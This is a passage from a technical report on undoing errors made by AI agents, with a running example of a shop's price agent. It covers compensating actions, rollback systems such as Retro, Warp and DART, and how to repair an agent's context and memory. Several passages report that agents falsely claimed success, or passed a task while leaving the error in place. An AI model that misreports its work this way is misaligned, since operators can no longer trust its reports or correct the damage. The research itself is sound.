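The guarantee holds only if one agent changes the service at a time and the undo restores the previous state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact undo is hard when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system. The guarantee also covers only what the other agents see between transactions, so the undo does not reverse the effect on a customer who used the service while *μ* was at 30.

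STRATUS would not have stopped the price agent either. Selling a desk for £80 raises no alert and breaks no machine, so *μ* would have been zero before and after every transaction. The rule would have helped only if the shop had added a measure that the mistake affects, such as average profit per item or refunds per hour.

### Who should devise the compensation

Fixing compensations in code lets a developer test them in advance and ensures that they do the same thing every time. The usual objection is that nobody can write recovery code for every path an agent might take. RAC partly addresses this because the developer only has to pair each tool with its reversal once, and the log supplies the order and inputs for the reversals.

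The stronger reason to use a model is that many compensations aren't simple reversals. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop may give a refund or store credit, depending on its policy, and it has to decide whether to cancel its restocking order and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. A pair such as "book" and "cancel" doesn't cover these choices. A model can also write a correction email that fits what the customer was told.

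A model can also make mistakes when choosing a compensating action, and it may repeat the error it is supposed to repair. If the operator asked the price agent at step 40 to calculate each customer's repayment, the wrong currency would still be in its context, so the repayments would be wrong too.

There is little evidence on this question. Despite their criticism, Perera and colleagues had a model find RAC's compensations in their main experiments. They also ran RAC with handwritten compensations on seven problems. One table shows both versions succeeding in every run, but another gives the model-based version only one success in three on one of the problems. The results suggest that RAC does well because of its log and fixed procedure, not because a person chose the compensations. But the problems were a weak test of a model's judgement, because it is easy to guess that "cancel flight"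 reverses "book flight".

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists as an open question when to roll back and when to let an agent repair its own partial work. On the 13 faults in the STRATUS experiment, undoing everything first worked much better than letting the model continue from the damage. However, the undo was nearly exact and acted on systems designed to return to a recorded state, whereas refunds and emails have no such undo.

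Fixed compensations can also make agents less likely to complete their tasks. Kang and colleagues added a simplified version of SagaLLM's register of compensations to six models and tested them on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Compared with no safeguard, the average score rose in seven of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in 11, including all six for the two strongest models. The score measures whether the agent completed the task, not how much harm the register prevented, so the result shows the register's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits.

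It is reasonable to hard-code the reversal wherever an exact one exists, and to let a model draft the rest for a person to approve. *POLAR* handles grades similarly. A model may propose a grade, but the system ignores it until a person accepts it. For errors found late, approval adds little work because a person is already involved, and one decision can cover all 60 emails.

RAC assumes that a tool without a registered compensation has no side effects, because otherwise it would stop whenever an agent printed a message, which cannot be undone. If the price agent's email tool had no registered compensation, RAC would skip the 60 emails and return the agent to work. Perera and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the user or a model decide which tools are harmless. It would be safer for the developer to list the harmless tools and have the software report everything else it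 could not undo.

### When every step has succeeded

All these systems start compensating when something goes wrong during the task. The price agent's steps all succeeded, so by the usual rule its saga completed and the software does not start compensation. A person has to start it, and the following parts of the procedure no longer fit this case.

The first is the missing compensation for the last step. A classical saga doesn't need *C*ₙ, because nothing can fail after *T*ₙ. But if someone finds the error a week later, the last step needs compensating like the others. In the lamp sale, the shop would have to cancel or recall the courier. Chang and Geng include *C*ₙ in their formula, but by their rule a failure at step *j* triggers only the compensations for the steps before it, so *C*ₙ would never run.

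The second is the scope. RAC compensates for everything in the log, and Perera and colleagues leave partial compensation for future work. That is sensible when a task has failed as a whole, but when an error is found late, much of the work may be correct, and the operator wants to reverse only what relied on the error. If the price agent had also corrected 40 product descriptions, undoing those corrections would do harm. A dependency graph like SagaLLM's helps if it records which facts each action relied on. A graph that records only that the refund followed the price change would not show that both relied on the currency.

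The third is the order of the compensating actions. The operator should restore the prices first and then write to customers. Reverse order would start with the emails, because they quoted the prices, but customers may keep buying at the wrong prices until those are restored. Customers who read the correction before then would also still find the wrong prices on the website.

The original and corrected amounts may also differ. In the lamp example, the agent refunded £15 when the customer was due £6. In a saga, the compensating action would be to ask for the £15 back, and the corrected agent would then send £6. It is simpler to ask for the £9 difference, or to let the customer keep it. The operator can combine the compensation with the corrected step in this way only because the correct refund is now known.

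### What has to be kept

The shop can compensate for an action only as long as it keeps what it needs to do so. Korth and colleagues note that software can sometimes derive a compensation automatically from the original program, the current data and the log. To do this when an error is found late, the software needs a log that goes back to the error and records each action's inputs, its result and the value it replaced. If the log records only that a price was set to £80, the software can't use that entry to restore the earlier price of £100.

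The log also has to cover every system the agent changed. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it along with every call, so the software can later find everything the task wrote in each system. The software could then restore a saved version in systems that keep versions and run a compensating action in those that don't. The identifier also helps when several agents work at once, since reversing one agent's work must not reverse another's.

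Some compensations have deadlines. The details that Chang and Geng save include booking references, prices, and cancellation policies with their deadlines. Suppose an agent makes three bookings that the user can cancel for free within 12, 24 and 48 hours respectively, and that detection latency is exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours. The chance of finding an error while all three windows are open is 1 − e^(−12/24), or 39%. The chance of finding it only after the longest window has closed is e^(−48/24), or 14%. The harness can use the deadlines to schedule a check of each booking shortly before its window closes, while the user can still cancel for free.

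Permissions can also expire. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design in which an agent can use only permissions that have not expired and that everyone who passed the task on to it also holds. Under such a rule, an agent that booked a hotel may be unable to cancel the booking a week later. To avoid this, the operator could let permission for an action include permission for its compensation. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead describes a system that requires separate authorisation for any compensation. The system records whether an action can be reversed but never reverses it automatically.

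Whether an agent should be able to compensate for its own actions without approval depends on when the error is found. If a third booking fails overnight, the agent should be able to cancel the first two without waking anyone. But if that permission lasted for months, a confused agent could use it to cancel correct bookings. A sensible compromise is for the permission to expire shortly after the task ends, and for a person to grant a new one if an error is found later.

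That works only if someone can still grant it. If the shop has changed payment companies since the refunds, it may no longer have access to the old account, and the compensating tool listed in the log may no longer exist.

### When a compensation fails

In Korth and colleagues' theory, a compensating transaction must complete once it has started, because aborting it would make no sense. Database software can keep retrying until the transaction succeeds, but nobody can guarantee that a compensating action outside the database will complete. If each of the 12 customers is independently 90% likely to return a refund, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹², or 28%. A saga's all-or-nothing guarantee therefore does not cover actions that need other people's cooperation.

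The operator can still reduce the number of failures by having the harness retry compensations that fail for temporary reasons, such as a payment service outage. Each compensation needs log entries and an idempotency key, like any other outward action. The harness should mark the original action as compensated once the reply to the compensation arrives, as RAC does. If the computer crashes halfway through, the log then shows which compensations still have to run.

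If a compensation fails permanently, the software can either continue with the others or stop. According to its published procedure, RAC stops at the first one that fails and reports the error to the user. In the flight example, if the airline refuses to cancel the second booking, RAC leaves the first one in place too. It would be better to cancel the first one anyway, since the two bookings don't depend on each other. Stopping makes sense only for compensations that depend on the failed one.

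A partly compensated task may be worse than a finished or an untouched one. Suppose the shop cancels an order because the price was wrong, and the refund then fails. The customer now has neither the goods nor the money. If the shop can't refund the customer soon, it may do better to send the goods at the wrong price. Before starting, the operator should check which compensations might fail, and begin with the ones that leave the customer no worse off if the next one fails. Here, the shop would refund the customer first and then cancel the order.

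A compensation can also run successfully and still be wrong. If the operator corrects the currency but uses last month's exchange rate, the 60 correction emails contain a second set of wrong prices. In Korth and colleagues' terms, the correction is itself a transaction committed erroneously, and the shop has to compensate for it too. Customers would then receive a third email, which some may not believe. Restoring a price twice does no harm, but each correction sent to a customer makes the next one less credible, so the operator should check the first correction more carefully than the agent's original emails.

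## Undoing an error that others have already acted on

Compensating actions deal with what the price agent did. By step 40, customers and staff had also acted, sometimes because of the wrong prices, and the operator has to decide what to do about those actions too.

A later operation *B* depends directly on an operation *A* if *B* read something *A* wrote, which means that the set of things *A* wrote, *W*(*A*), overlaps the set *B* read, *R*(*B*). The dependents of an error are all the operations that depend on it, directly or through a chain of others. The 300 prices are dependents of the misread currency, and so are the nine orders, because each used one of those prices. A chain can also reach work that looks unrelated. If one of the nine customers bought the last desk, the next visitor may have found it sold out and bought a different one at a correct price.

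The number of dependent orders grows for as long as the error goes unnoticed. Nine orders in 18 minutes is 30 an hour, and at that rate the shop would have 2,160 after three days.

### Three ways to treat the nine orders

Suppose that in the same 18 minutes, 14 other customers bought products whose prices the agent had not changed, and a staff member corrected a product description. The operator can restore the whole database, undo only the error and whatever depended on it, or leave past transactions as they are and correct the prices from now on.

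| Response | Nine orders at wrong prices | 14 correct orders | Staff's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database | Records lost, payments remain | Records lost, payments remain | Lost |
| Undo only the dependents | Shop asks each customer whether to go ahead at the right price | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correct forward | Shop honours the price the customer paid | Unchanged | Unchanged |

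Restoring everything does the most damage here, because the shop loses its record of orders that 23 customers have paid for. It makes sense only when the error is minutes old and nobody else has touched the database.

Correcting forward is the simplest option. If the shop loses £20 on each wrongly priced order, honouring nine of them costs £180, which is probably worth paying to avoid writing to nine customers. Honouring 2,160 would cost £43,200, so the shop would have good reason to find out which orders it has not yet sent and contact those customers.

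Undoing only the actions that depended on the error keeps the most correct work, but software cannot always determine what would have happened without the error. A program can work out that the desk should have cost £100 instead of £80, but not whether the customer would have bought it at the higher price.

### Rewind, repair and replay

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) built an undo system for an e-mail server, to recover from operator mistakes such as a misconfigured spam filter. The operator rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake, then repairs the fault in any way that works. The system then replays everything the users did after the snapshot.

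The replay works because the system logs what users asked for, not what the server did. A program between the users and the server records each request as one of 13 "verbs", such as delivering or deleting a message. The repaired server processes the verbs again, so a message that the faulty filter had rejected now arrives. The mail protocol identifies messages by numbers that can change when a folder changes, so a replayed request to delete message 7 might delete the wrong one. To prevent this, the system adds a permanent identifier to each message.

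After the replay, users may find that messages they have already read are missing or different. The system keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with what they would see now. If something is missing or has changed, it puts an apology and an explanation in their mailbox. It ignores messages that newly appear, because the user's mail program usually masks these differences when it sorts messages.

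Decisions that users made after reading the old version are harder to handle. A user may have deleted a message because of what it said, and the replay may have changed its text. The system usually cancels such a deletion and tells the user, who can delete the message again.

Rejected mail is a similar problem. Once a sender has received a failure notice, the system must not deliver the message on replay, because the sender may already have reacted to the notice. The system therefore delays the final notice, typically by four hours, and meanwhile tells the sender that it is still trying to deliver the message. This gives the operator time to repair the fault without confusing the sender.

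Brown and Patterson tested their email undo system under a simulated peak load of 10,000 users. It added about half a second to the median mail-reading session, and they estimated that its log would fill a 120 GB disk in three weeks. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, mostly because they had to work around a storage system that could not go back without deleting later snapshots. Replaying was only 1.3 times as fast as the original activity, so a week at that load would take more than five days to replay, while new mail kept arriving. They did not test whether the system helps human operators.

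A shop that copied this design would have to decide what an order verb contains. If it contains only the product, the replay charges £100 to a customer who agreed to pay £80. If it also contains the price, the replay sells the desk for £80 again. Under Brown and Patterson's rule for later decisions, the shop would cancel the order and explain, which is safe for the shop but annoys a customer willing to pay either price.

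### Re-running only what the error touched

Replaying everything is wasteful when most of the work had nothing to do with the error. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a selective undo system called Retro, which undoes an attacker's changes to a Linux computer and re-runs only the legitimate work that those changes affected.

During normal use, Retro takes periodic snapshots of the files and logs the programs' requests to the operating system, with what each request read and wrote. After an intrusion, an administrator identifies the action that started it, and Retro does the following:

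1. It replaces the bad action with a harmless one, such as writing nothing to the file.
2. It restores the file from a snapshot taken before the bad action, then repeats the legitimate writes to it in their original order.
3. It finds every later action that read the file and compares what that action would read now with what it read originally.
4. If the two are the same, it leaves the action alone. If they differ, it restores whatever the action changed, re-runs it, and applies the same check to everything that read the new results.

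Suppose an attacker adds an account to a computer's password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, later logs in. The login program reads the whole altered file but needs only Alice's line. Retro therefore logs the lookup as a separate unit whose result is that one line. Repairing the file removes the attacker's account but leaves Alice's line unchanged, so her login and everything she did afterwards can stay.

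In one attack on a real machine, where the attacker changed the administrator's password, the comparison reduced the number of processes Retro re-ran from 430 to one. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier system called Taser, which followed the links without re-running anything, wrongly reverted hundreds or thousands of files. When users told Taser to ignore some kinds of link, it missed parts of some attacks.

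Retro repaired all ten attacks in the tests, six of them without help. In two more, someone had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, a user had to redo some work. One of these attacks replaced the login program, so every later login depended on it, and Retro re-ran 530 processes with or without the comparison. The shop would have a similar problem if the agent had changed the software that calculates every price at checkout.

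Retro cannot undo what users have already seen. If a program would now print something different, Retro emails the user a list of the differences. If it would send different data over the network, Retro asks the administrator whether to ignore the difference, send the data again, or deal with it by hand.

Keeping such a detailed log slows the system and takes a lot of disk space. On a website for submitting conference papers, Retro added 35% to the running time and logged about 4 GB a day. On the heaviest workloads it added up to 127% and logged 100 to 150 GB a day, although using a spare processor core removed much of the slowdown. At those rates a 2 TB disk holds about a year of logs for the website, or two weeks for the heaviest workloads. An administrator who finds an attack later than that cannot undo its first step directly. Undoing a small attack took only 0.3 seconds, or 4.7 seconds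 when the log was 10,000 times larger.

### Applying the fix to the past

Retro needs someone to find the action that caused the damage. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which repairs websites without this step. The administrator supplies a corrected version of the faulty program file and the date it should apply from. Warp then re-runs every past request that used the file. Requests that behave as before were unaffected by the fault, and Warp traces the effects of the others through the database.

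Warp keeps every version of every database row and the period in which it was current, so it can run an old query against the data of that time. It also divides each table into partitions, for example by page title in a wiki, and skips queries that read only partitions the repair has not changed. It reuses the recorded results of functions that return the time or a random number, since new results would make unaffected requests look different. Visitors keep using the site while Warp builds the repaired version, and the site stops only briefly for the switch.

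Some actions make no sense in the repaired version, such as an edit to a page that the attacker had created. Warp sets these aside until the user next logs in, then shows the old page, the repaired page and the original action so the user can decide what to do.

Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on six attacks on the wiki software MediaWiki, and it recovered from all of them with little help from users. Warp reduced the number of requests the site could handle by 24 to 27%, and its logs took up 2 to 3.2 GB a day. It cannot undo the theft of private information, but it can help identify the users affected.

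Warp's approach would suit the price error well if ordinary software had made it, because the operator would know the fix (the right currency) but not its consequences. With a price table partitioned by product, Warp could skip the pages on which the 14 other customers saw their products. A page that lists all products by price would have changed, so Warp would re-run the visits to it. But if a customer had clicked there on a lamp that the re-run found at the same price, the order could stay. For the nine wrong orders, Warp would have to ask the customers.

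All this relies on the shop's own records. In *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich describe an early prototype that extends Retro's method to attacks that spread between machines. It could help a company that runs all the machines involved, but a shop cannot log or re-run what happens inside its payment company.

### When one failed part can be restored on its own

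An agent's harness faces a smaller version of this problem whenever it retries one part of a task. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. One part of the task checks three people's calendars and proposes times, and the next picks a time and sends invitations. The harness then finds that the calendar data was out of date. It can easily restore and rerun the first part, but the invitations have gone out, and the new list of times may not include the one they give.

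DART is a system that decides whether such a restore is valid. It works with agents whose tasks have an explicit structure, and a developer has to describe each part in advance: where it starts, when it counts as finished, which data it takes in and passes on, and which effects a rollback may not cross. When a part fails, DART works out which occurrence of it failed, since an agent may run the same part several times. It then looks for the latest checkpoint of that occurrence that meets these conditions:

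- Restoring it affects only the failed part.
- No later, finished part has used output that the restore would take back.
- The restore does not cross an effect that the developer has ruled out.

If no checkpoint qualifies, DART re-runs the whole task instead of restoring locally. Yang and colleagues prove that the condition about later parts is necessary. A harness that takes back one part's output cannot guarantee a valid result unless it also compensates for, cancels or rolls back any later part that depended on that output.

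DART was tested with language-model agents on three kinds of task: planning a route with stops, filling in a schedule, and diagnosing and repairing a fault. The tests injected failures and compared DART with re-running the whole task and with always returning to the start of the failed part. The table covers failures that occurred after some work had become final, and it gives the median number of repeated actions.

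| Task | Restore the start of the failed part | Re-run everything | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | Failed every time | Succeeded, 18 actions repeated | Succeeded, 1 action repeated |
| Schedule | Failed every time | Succeeded, 29 actions repeated | Succeeded, 1 action repeated |
| Diagnosis | Failed every time | Succeeded, 16.5 actions repeated | Succeeded, 2 actions repeated |

DART succeeded in these cases by rolling back to a later point. In one schedule case, the agent had submitted the schedule and then failed to display the final result. Restoring the start of that part was not allowed because it came before the submission. DART instead restored a checkpoint saved after the submission and repeated only the display. On ordinary failures, where nothing was final, it repeated as many actions as the simpler method. A version built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed the schedule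 cases with final work but succeeded on the route-planning ones.

Yang and colleagues also checked DART's decisions in 47 recoveries across these tasks and two simpler, fully predictable ones. By their rules, none of the 35 restores DART allowed were unsafe, and all 12 it blocked would have been. The team wrote the rules and the checks itself and had no independent reviewers.

The study leaves out errors that raise no alarm, so it offers little help in finding the price agent's mistake. Once the operator has found it, DART's test quickly rules out re-running step 4 alone as invalid, because that step's output has fed into prices, refunds and emails. DART would then re-run the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call always safe. That holds in a test environment, but re-running the scheduling assistant would send a second set of invitations, and re-running the price agent could repeat its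 refunds.

DART is also stricter than Retro in that it blocks a restore as soon as a later part has used the output, without checking whether the output would change. The harness could instead re-run the calendar check in a separate copy and compare the results. The invitations would need further work only if the chosen time was no longer free.

### Why dependencies are hard to trace through a language model

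Retro can stop early because many of the programs it re-runs use only a small, known part of what they read. But a language model reads its whole context at every step. From step 5 onward, the price agent's context contains the wrong currency, so a check that compares each step's input with the corrected one finds a difference at all 36 remaining steps. Any rule that treats everything in the context as a possible influence marks all of the agent's later work as dependent on the error.

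Suppose the agent also corrected 40 product descriptions after step 4. Currency has little to do with their content, so undoing all 40 corrections would waste good work. But the operator cannot exempt descriptions altogether, because the agent may have called a table "our cheapest in oak" based on a wrong price. As with Taser, following every link undoes legitimate work, but ignoring a whole class of links misses some of the damage.

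DART avoids the question by using the developer's list of what each part reads and writes. It deliberately assumes that a part reads everything on its list, so it can block a restore that would have been safe. But the model may also see data that is not on the list. If the developer has not listed prices as an input to the description-writing part, DART would miss the oak table. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much a model's decisions depend on text outside the listed inputs.

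The harness could instead compare outputs, as Retro does when a re-run program makes the same requests as before. For each later change, it would give the model the corrected context and check whether the model still makes that change. If the new description of the chair matches the old one, the old one can stay. The harness has to compare changes product by product, because a re-run agent may take the products in a different order. It also has to keep the re-run's tool calls from reaching real services.

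A model may write two different descriptions from the same context, so a different answer does not prove that the error was the cause. To check, the harness would also have to re-run each step with the original context and see how much the answers vary. Five runs with each context for 36 steps come to 360 model calls. That is reasonable for one agent but hard to justify for the 2,160 orders, where a simple database query finds the affected ones.

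The harness can easily check an exact value such as a price by recalculating it with the right currency and seeing whether it changes. A person usually has to check free text such as emails and descriptions, but can start with the passages that mention money.

Developers can limit in advance how much work will depend on an error by dividing the work among agents with separate contexts. One agent could read the supplier's list and return only the costs, while another writes descriptions from the product sheets and never sees a price. The harness can then log exactly what passes between them, much as Retro logs the one line of the password file that a login needs. The wrong currency would never reach the descriptions, but an agent that sees only its own part of the work is less likely to notice errors in the rest, so the misread currency might go undetected for longer.

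## Restoring an agent's context and memory

If the operator restores the 300 prices and deals with the refunds and emails, but lets the price agent continue in the same conversation, the agent may lower the prices again because the conversation still contains the wrong currency. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) ran a test of this kind, in which the harness corrected an earlier error and an agent then continued the task. The agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

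### How a mistake becomes an accepted fact

At step 4 the price agent finds a chair listed at a cost of 30, reads this as $30 instead of £30, and writes that the chair costs £24. The list and the misreading are both in the context, so the model could still compare them. A few steps later it sets the chair's price at twice the cost, £48 instead of £60. From then on it works with £24 and £48 and has no reason to look at the list again. By step 40 the context contains dozens of figures that agree because they all come from the same misreading, and the model may mistake them for independent confirmation.

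Once the harness has summarised the older steps, for example as "costs updated, chair £24", the context no longer shows where the £24 came from. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries can do well on general recall tests but still omit the exact date or identifier that a later action needs.

The memory note carries the error into other tasks. A week later, a new session loads the note "this supplier bills in dollars" and converts the supplier's next list from dollars. The session applies the note correctly, so an operator who searches its log for a faulty decision will find none.

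An agent that gets stuck may add false statements of its own. The coding agents studied by Zhao and colleagues often claimed success when they could not recover. About 84% of these fabrications began at or after the lock-in point, beyond which the agent made no successful correction. A summary based on such an agent's final report would carry the false claim into the next session.

### Four ways to repair the conversation

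The operator can add a correction to the conversation, cut the conversation back to before the error, cut it back and add a short account of what happened, or start a new conversation from a verified summary. The table assumes the price database is already correct.

| Repair | What the agent keeps | What it loses | Main danger for the price agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correction | Everything | Nothing | It goes on using figures based on the wrong currency |
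| Cut back to step 3 | Steps 1 to 3 | The error, and all knowledge of the refunds and emails | It misreads the list again, or acts as if it had contacted nobody |
| Cut back and add an account | Steps 1 to 3, the cause of the error, and the outside actions | The details of steps 4 to 40 | The account is wrong or incomplete |
| Start afresh from a verified summary | Only what the operator has checked | Everything else, including correct work | The summary omits something the agent needs |

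Adding a correction works best when the agent has done little since the error. At step 5, "the supplier charges in pounds" would probably be enough. At step 40, the agent also has to identify £24, £48 and the memory note as wrong, and may miss some. The correction should therefore name the figures that depend on the currency or tell the agent to recalculate them from the list.

Cutting back the context removes all the wrong figures at once. But if a customer then asks why the shop emailed about a price, the agent has no record of the email in its context and may reply that the shop didn't send one. The action log can stop the harness from sending a second refund, but it doesn't restore any record of the first one to the agent's context.

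An account fills this gap. For the price agent, it could explain that an earlier attempt mistook the supplier's prices, which are in pounds, for dollars, and that the operator has restored the shop's prices. It would then list the 12 refunds and 60 emails and state what the shop has since done about them. The harness should copy this list from the action log, because the agent's recollection may be wrong. In SagaLLM, Chang and Geng also log the reasoning behind each operation and the alternatives the model considered. The reasoning can help the operator find where an error began, but it should stay out of the account because it contains the mistake.

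The account also has to distinguish what is still true from what the rollback has undone, or it would introduce a new error. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a memory for this purpose, stored outside the checkpoints. It holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, the milestones of earlier attempts, and the reason the latest attempt failed. It leaves out the agent's current state, which comes from the restored checkpoint. In a simulated house, for example, the agent could keep the fact that a drawer contains a key, but not the claim that it is holding the key. For the price agent, "the chair costs £48 in the shop" stopped being true when the operator restored the database, but "the shop has emailed 60 customers" is still true.

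Starting afresh gives the operator the most control over the information the agent works from, because someone checks each statement in the summary against its source, such as the supplier's list, the price database or the payment service's records. This can also remove errors that nobody has noticed yet. But if staff told the agent at step 2 to leave clearance items alone and the summary omits this, the agent will change those items' prices. A fresh start makes sense when the operator can't find where the error began, or when the harness has kept only a summary of the earlier conversation.

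For the price agent, the operator should cut the context back to step 3 and add an account of what happened. The cause is known, and only three correct steps come before it, so a fresh start would avoid little extra trouble.

### Telling an agent about its error

*SecondChance* tested how much information an agent needs to correct an error when it keeps the whole conversation. Dokme and colleagues took 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated customer service, in sequences of requests to software tools, and in personal apps. They restored the state just after each error and had models continue from there, usually with a conversation that a different model had produced. The models faced each error under four conditions, each giving more help than the last. The table shows the results for all 12 models and for the best one, GPT-6.1-sol, which did not attempt the app tasks.

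| What the agent was told | All models: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| An earlier action was an error | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action it was | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| What the action changed, how to undo it, and when to involve the user | 11% | 43% | 27% |

A full recovery also required the agent to finish the task without damaging anything else. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the error, follow company policy and make no false claims.

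The rates are low partly because some of the errors could not be fixed. Before the test, Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the 129 errors could be fixed and 15 could not, but they couldn't tell for the other 57. On the fixable errors outside the app tasks, the best model fully recovered in 54% of runs with a repair plan. Six of the 12 models recovered in fewer than 10%.

These results suggest that an operator should tell the agent what it changed because of the error and how to repair it, rather than only saying "you got the currency wrong". An agent's acknowledgement of an error is also weak evidence that it will fix it. Given a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its customer-service runs and corrected it in none. In 26% of its runs it also made further changes to what the error had affected, for example by buying data for a phone line on which the earlier agent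 had wrongly enabled roaming.

Completing a task doesn't prove that the error is gone. In the app tasks, 84 runs passed the test for the original task, but 40 of them left the error in place. In some of those 40, the agent had made a payment twice and never recovered the money.

Correcting only some of the errors may be little better than correcting none. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, compared with 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference, because their errors would also be easier to correct. But the price agent could still fail if it recalculated the prices and left the memory note unchanged.

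Agents can also misidentify the cause of an error. Zhao and colleagues found that agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed coding runs, and that these repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. An operator who has traced the error to step 4 can save the agent this search by telling it where the error occurred.

### Cutting back, with and without notes

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, tested how much the history of a failed attempt hurts the next agent. For *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta had gpt-4o-mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. Five stronger models then continued from the states left by the failed attempts.

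The five models solved an average of 26.3% of the original tasks from a clean start and 11.2% of the recovery tasks. The comparison probably overstates the damage, because the recovery tasks include only those gpt-4o-mini failed, which leaves out the ones easy enough for it to solve.

Letta gave new agents either the files a failed agent had damaged, those files plus a summary of its actions, or those files plus its full history of actions. The new agents did best with the files alone, worse with the summary, and worst with the full history, because knowing what the failed agent had done distracted them more than it helped.

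This seems to contradict the advice to give the restored agent an account, but Letta's agents still had damaged files, and the summary described the earlier agent's actions without explaining what was wrong with them. In other experiments, where the system restored the environment and passed on a lesson, the lesson helped. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* compared the parts of its method on simulated science experiments, using DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

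| Method | Environment restored | Lessons kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No | No | 67.9% |
| Lessons only | No | Yes | 70.5% |
| Rollback only | Yes | No | 69.4% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 76.8% |

Rollback alone raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, and lessons alone raised it by 2.6. Together they raised it by 8.9 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. A lesson can't repair a damaged environment, and an agent that returns to a clean one without a lesson may repeat its mistake. Similarly, in *AgentRewind*, GPT-5.4 did worse with rollback but no note than with no rollback.

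*AgentRewind* also tested restarting the task with the files reset to their original state and notes for the agent on its earlier attempts. More tasks succeeded than when the agent carried on from its mistakes, but fewer than when it went back to a chosen checkpoint with notes. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which describes a method of training agents to rewind, also distinguishes a restart, which discards the correct early work along with the error, from a rewind, which keeps that work. Neither comparison tested a summary that a person had verified, so they show the disadvantage of a restart only when the agent writes its own notes.

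The note can be very short. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), one agent repairs the environment, and the system then cuts the main agent's conversation back to the same point and adds a message that the environment has been recovered. This message is enough to explain the changed screen to the main agent, but it would not stop the price agent from misreading the list again.

Other systems give the agent an explanation of its error. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which a second model, the assistant, reviews the run after every action. If it finds an error, the system restores the environment to its state before the error and gives the agent the assistant's explanation. The system limits how far back it can go in one rollback, so that the agent does not lose too much detail.

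*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* reran GA-Rollback with three models on three sets of tasks and got mixed results. Compared with an ordinary agent, the average success rate rose from 39.2% to 41.0% with Qwen3-14B, but fell from 62.9% to 47.7% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 71.9% to 70.0% with Qwen3.8-27B. On the science experiments, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the paper's own method. The frequent rollbacks probably discarded good work. The paper's team was testing a competing method and may not have found GA-Rollback's best settings.

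Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, let a web-browsing agent return to earlier pages. After each action, the model decides whether to continue or go back, and to which page. If it goes back, the system reopens that page's address and removes the later steps from the record of the run. On two sets of tasks on live websites, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 20.9% to 24.1% on one and from 38.1% to 44.3% on the other. Qwen2.5-72B gained 2.8 and 2.3 points, small enough to be partly chance.

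Reopening a page does not cancel anything the agent did on it. If the agent places an order and then returns to the product page, the order stands, but the steps that placed it are no longer in the record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reverse such changes. Finding information on a website usually has no side effects, so cutting back is much safer there than in the price agent's work.

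### Whether stronger models recover better

Stronger models generally do better, but a model's success rate from a clean start is a poor predictor of how well it recovers. In Letta's test, Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most tasks from a clean start (34.8%) but ranked third in recovery, while GPT-5 solved only 20.2% and ranked first in recovery.

Newer models show a similar gap. Hu and colleagues had six agents resume their own failed runs. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of ordinary tasks when given three tries, but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of the ordinary tasks and noticed up to 26.1% of its errors. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44.0% of its errors when it resumed five steps after them, the highest rate for any of the six on its own failures, but it completed none of those tasks.

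This comparison is partly unfair to strong models because each agent resumed its own failures, and the tasks a strong model fails are probably harder. *SecondChance* avoids this problem by giving every model the same errors, and there the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, did lead. It was the only one to recover fully from any customer-service error without help, and it told the user about the error in 74% of its unassisted and partly assisted runs, compared with at most 6% for any other model. Among the open models, size made little difference. Gemma-4-31B recovered more often with a plan than Qwen3-235B, which has several times as many parameters.

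Training can improve recovery separately from general ability. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which an agent inherited an error and then completed the task. After training, the model noticed 35.2% of its errors, up from 19.9%. The same amount of training on successful runs without errors raised that share only to 23.6%. Although the trained model was much weaker than Kimi-K3 on ordinary tasks, it did better on Kimi-K3's own failures when it took over at the error, completing 16.6% compared with 11.6%. This advantage disappeared when it took over 15 or more steps after the error.

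Replacing the price agent's model is a weak remedy on its own. Even GPT-6.1-sol left most errors uncorrected when working from a contaminated conversation. A repair plan roughly doubled its correction rate.

### Finding and correcting bad memory notes

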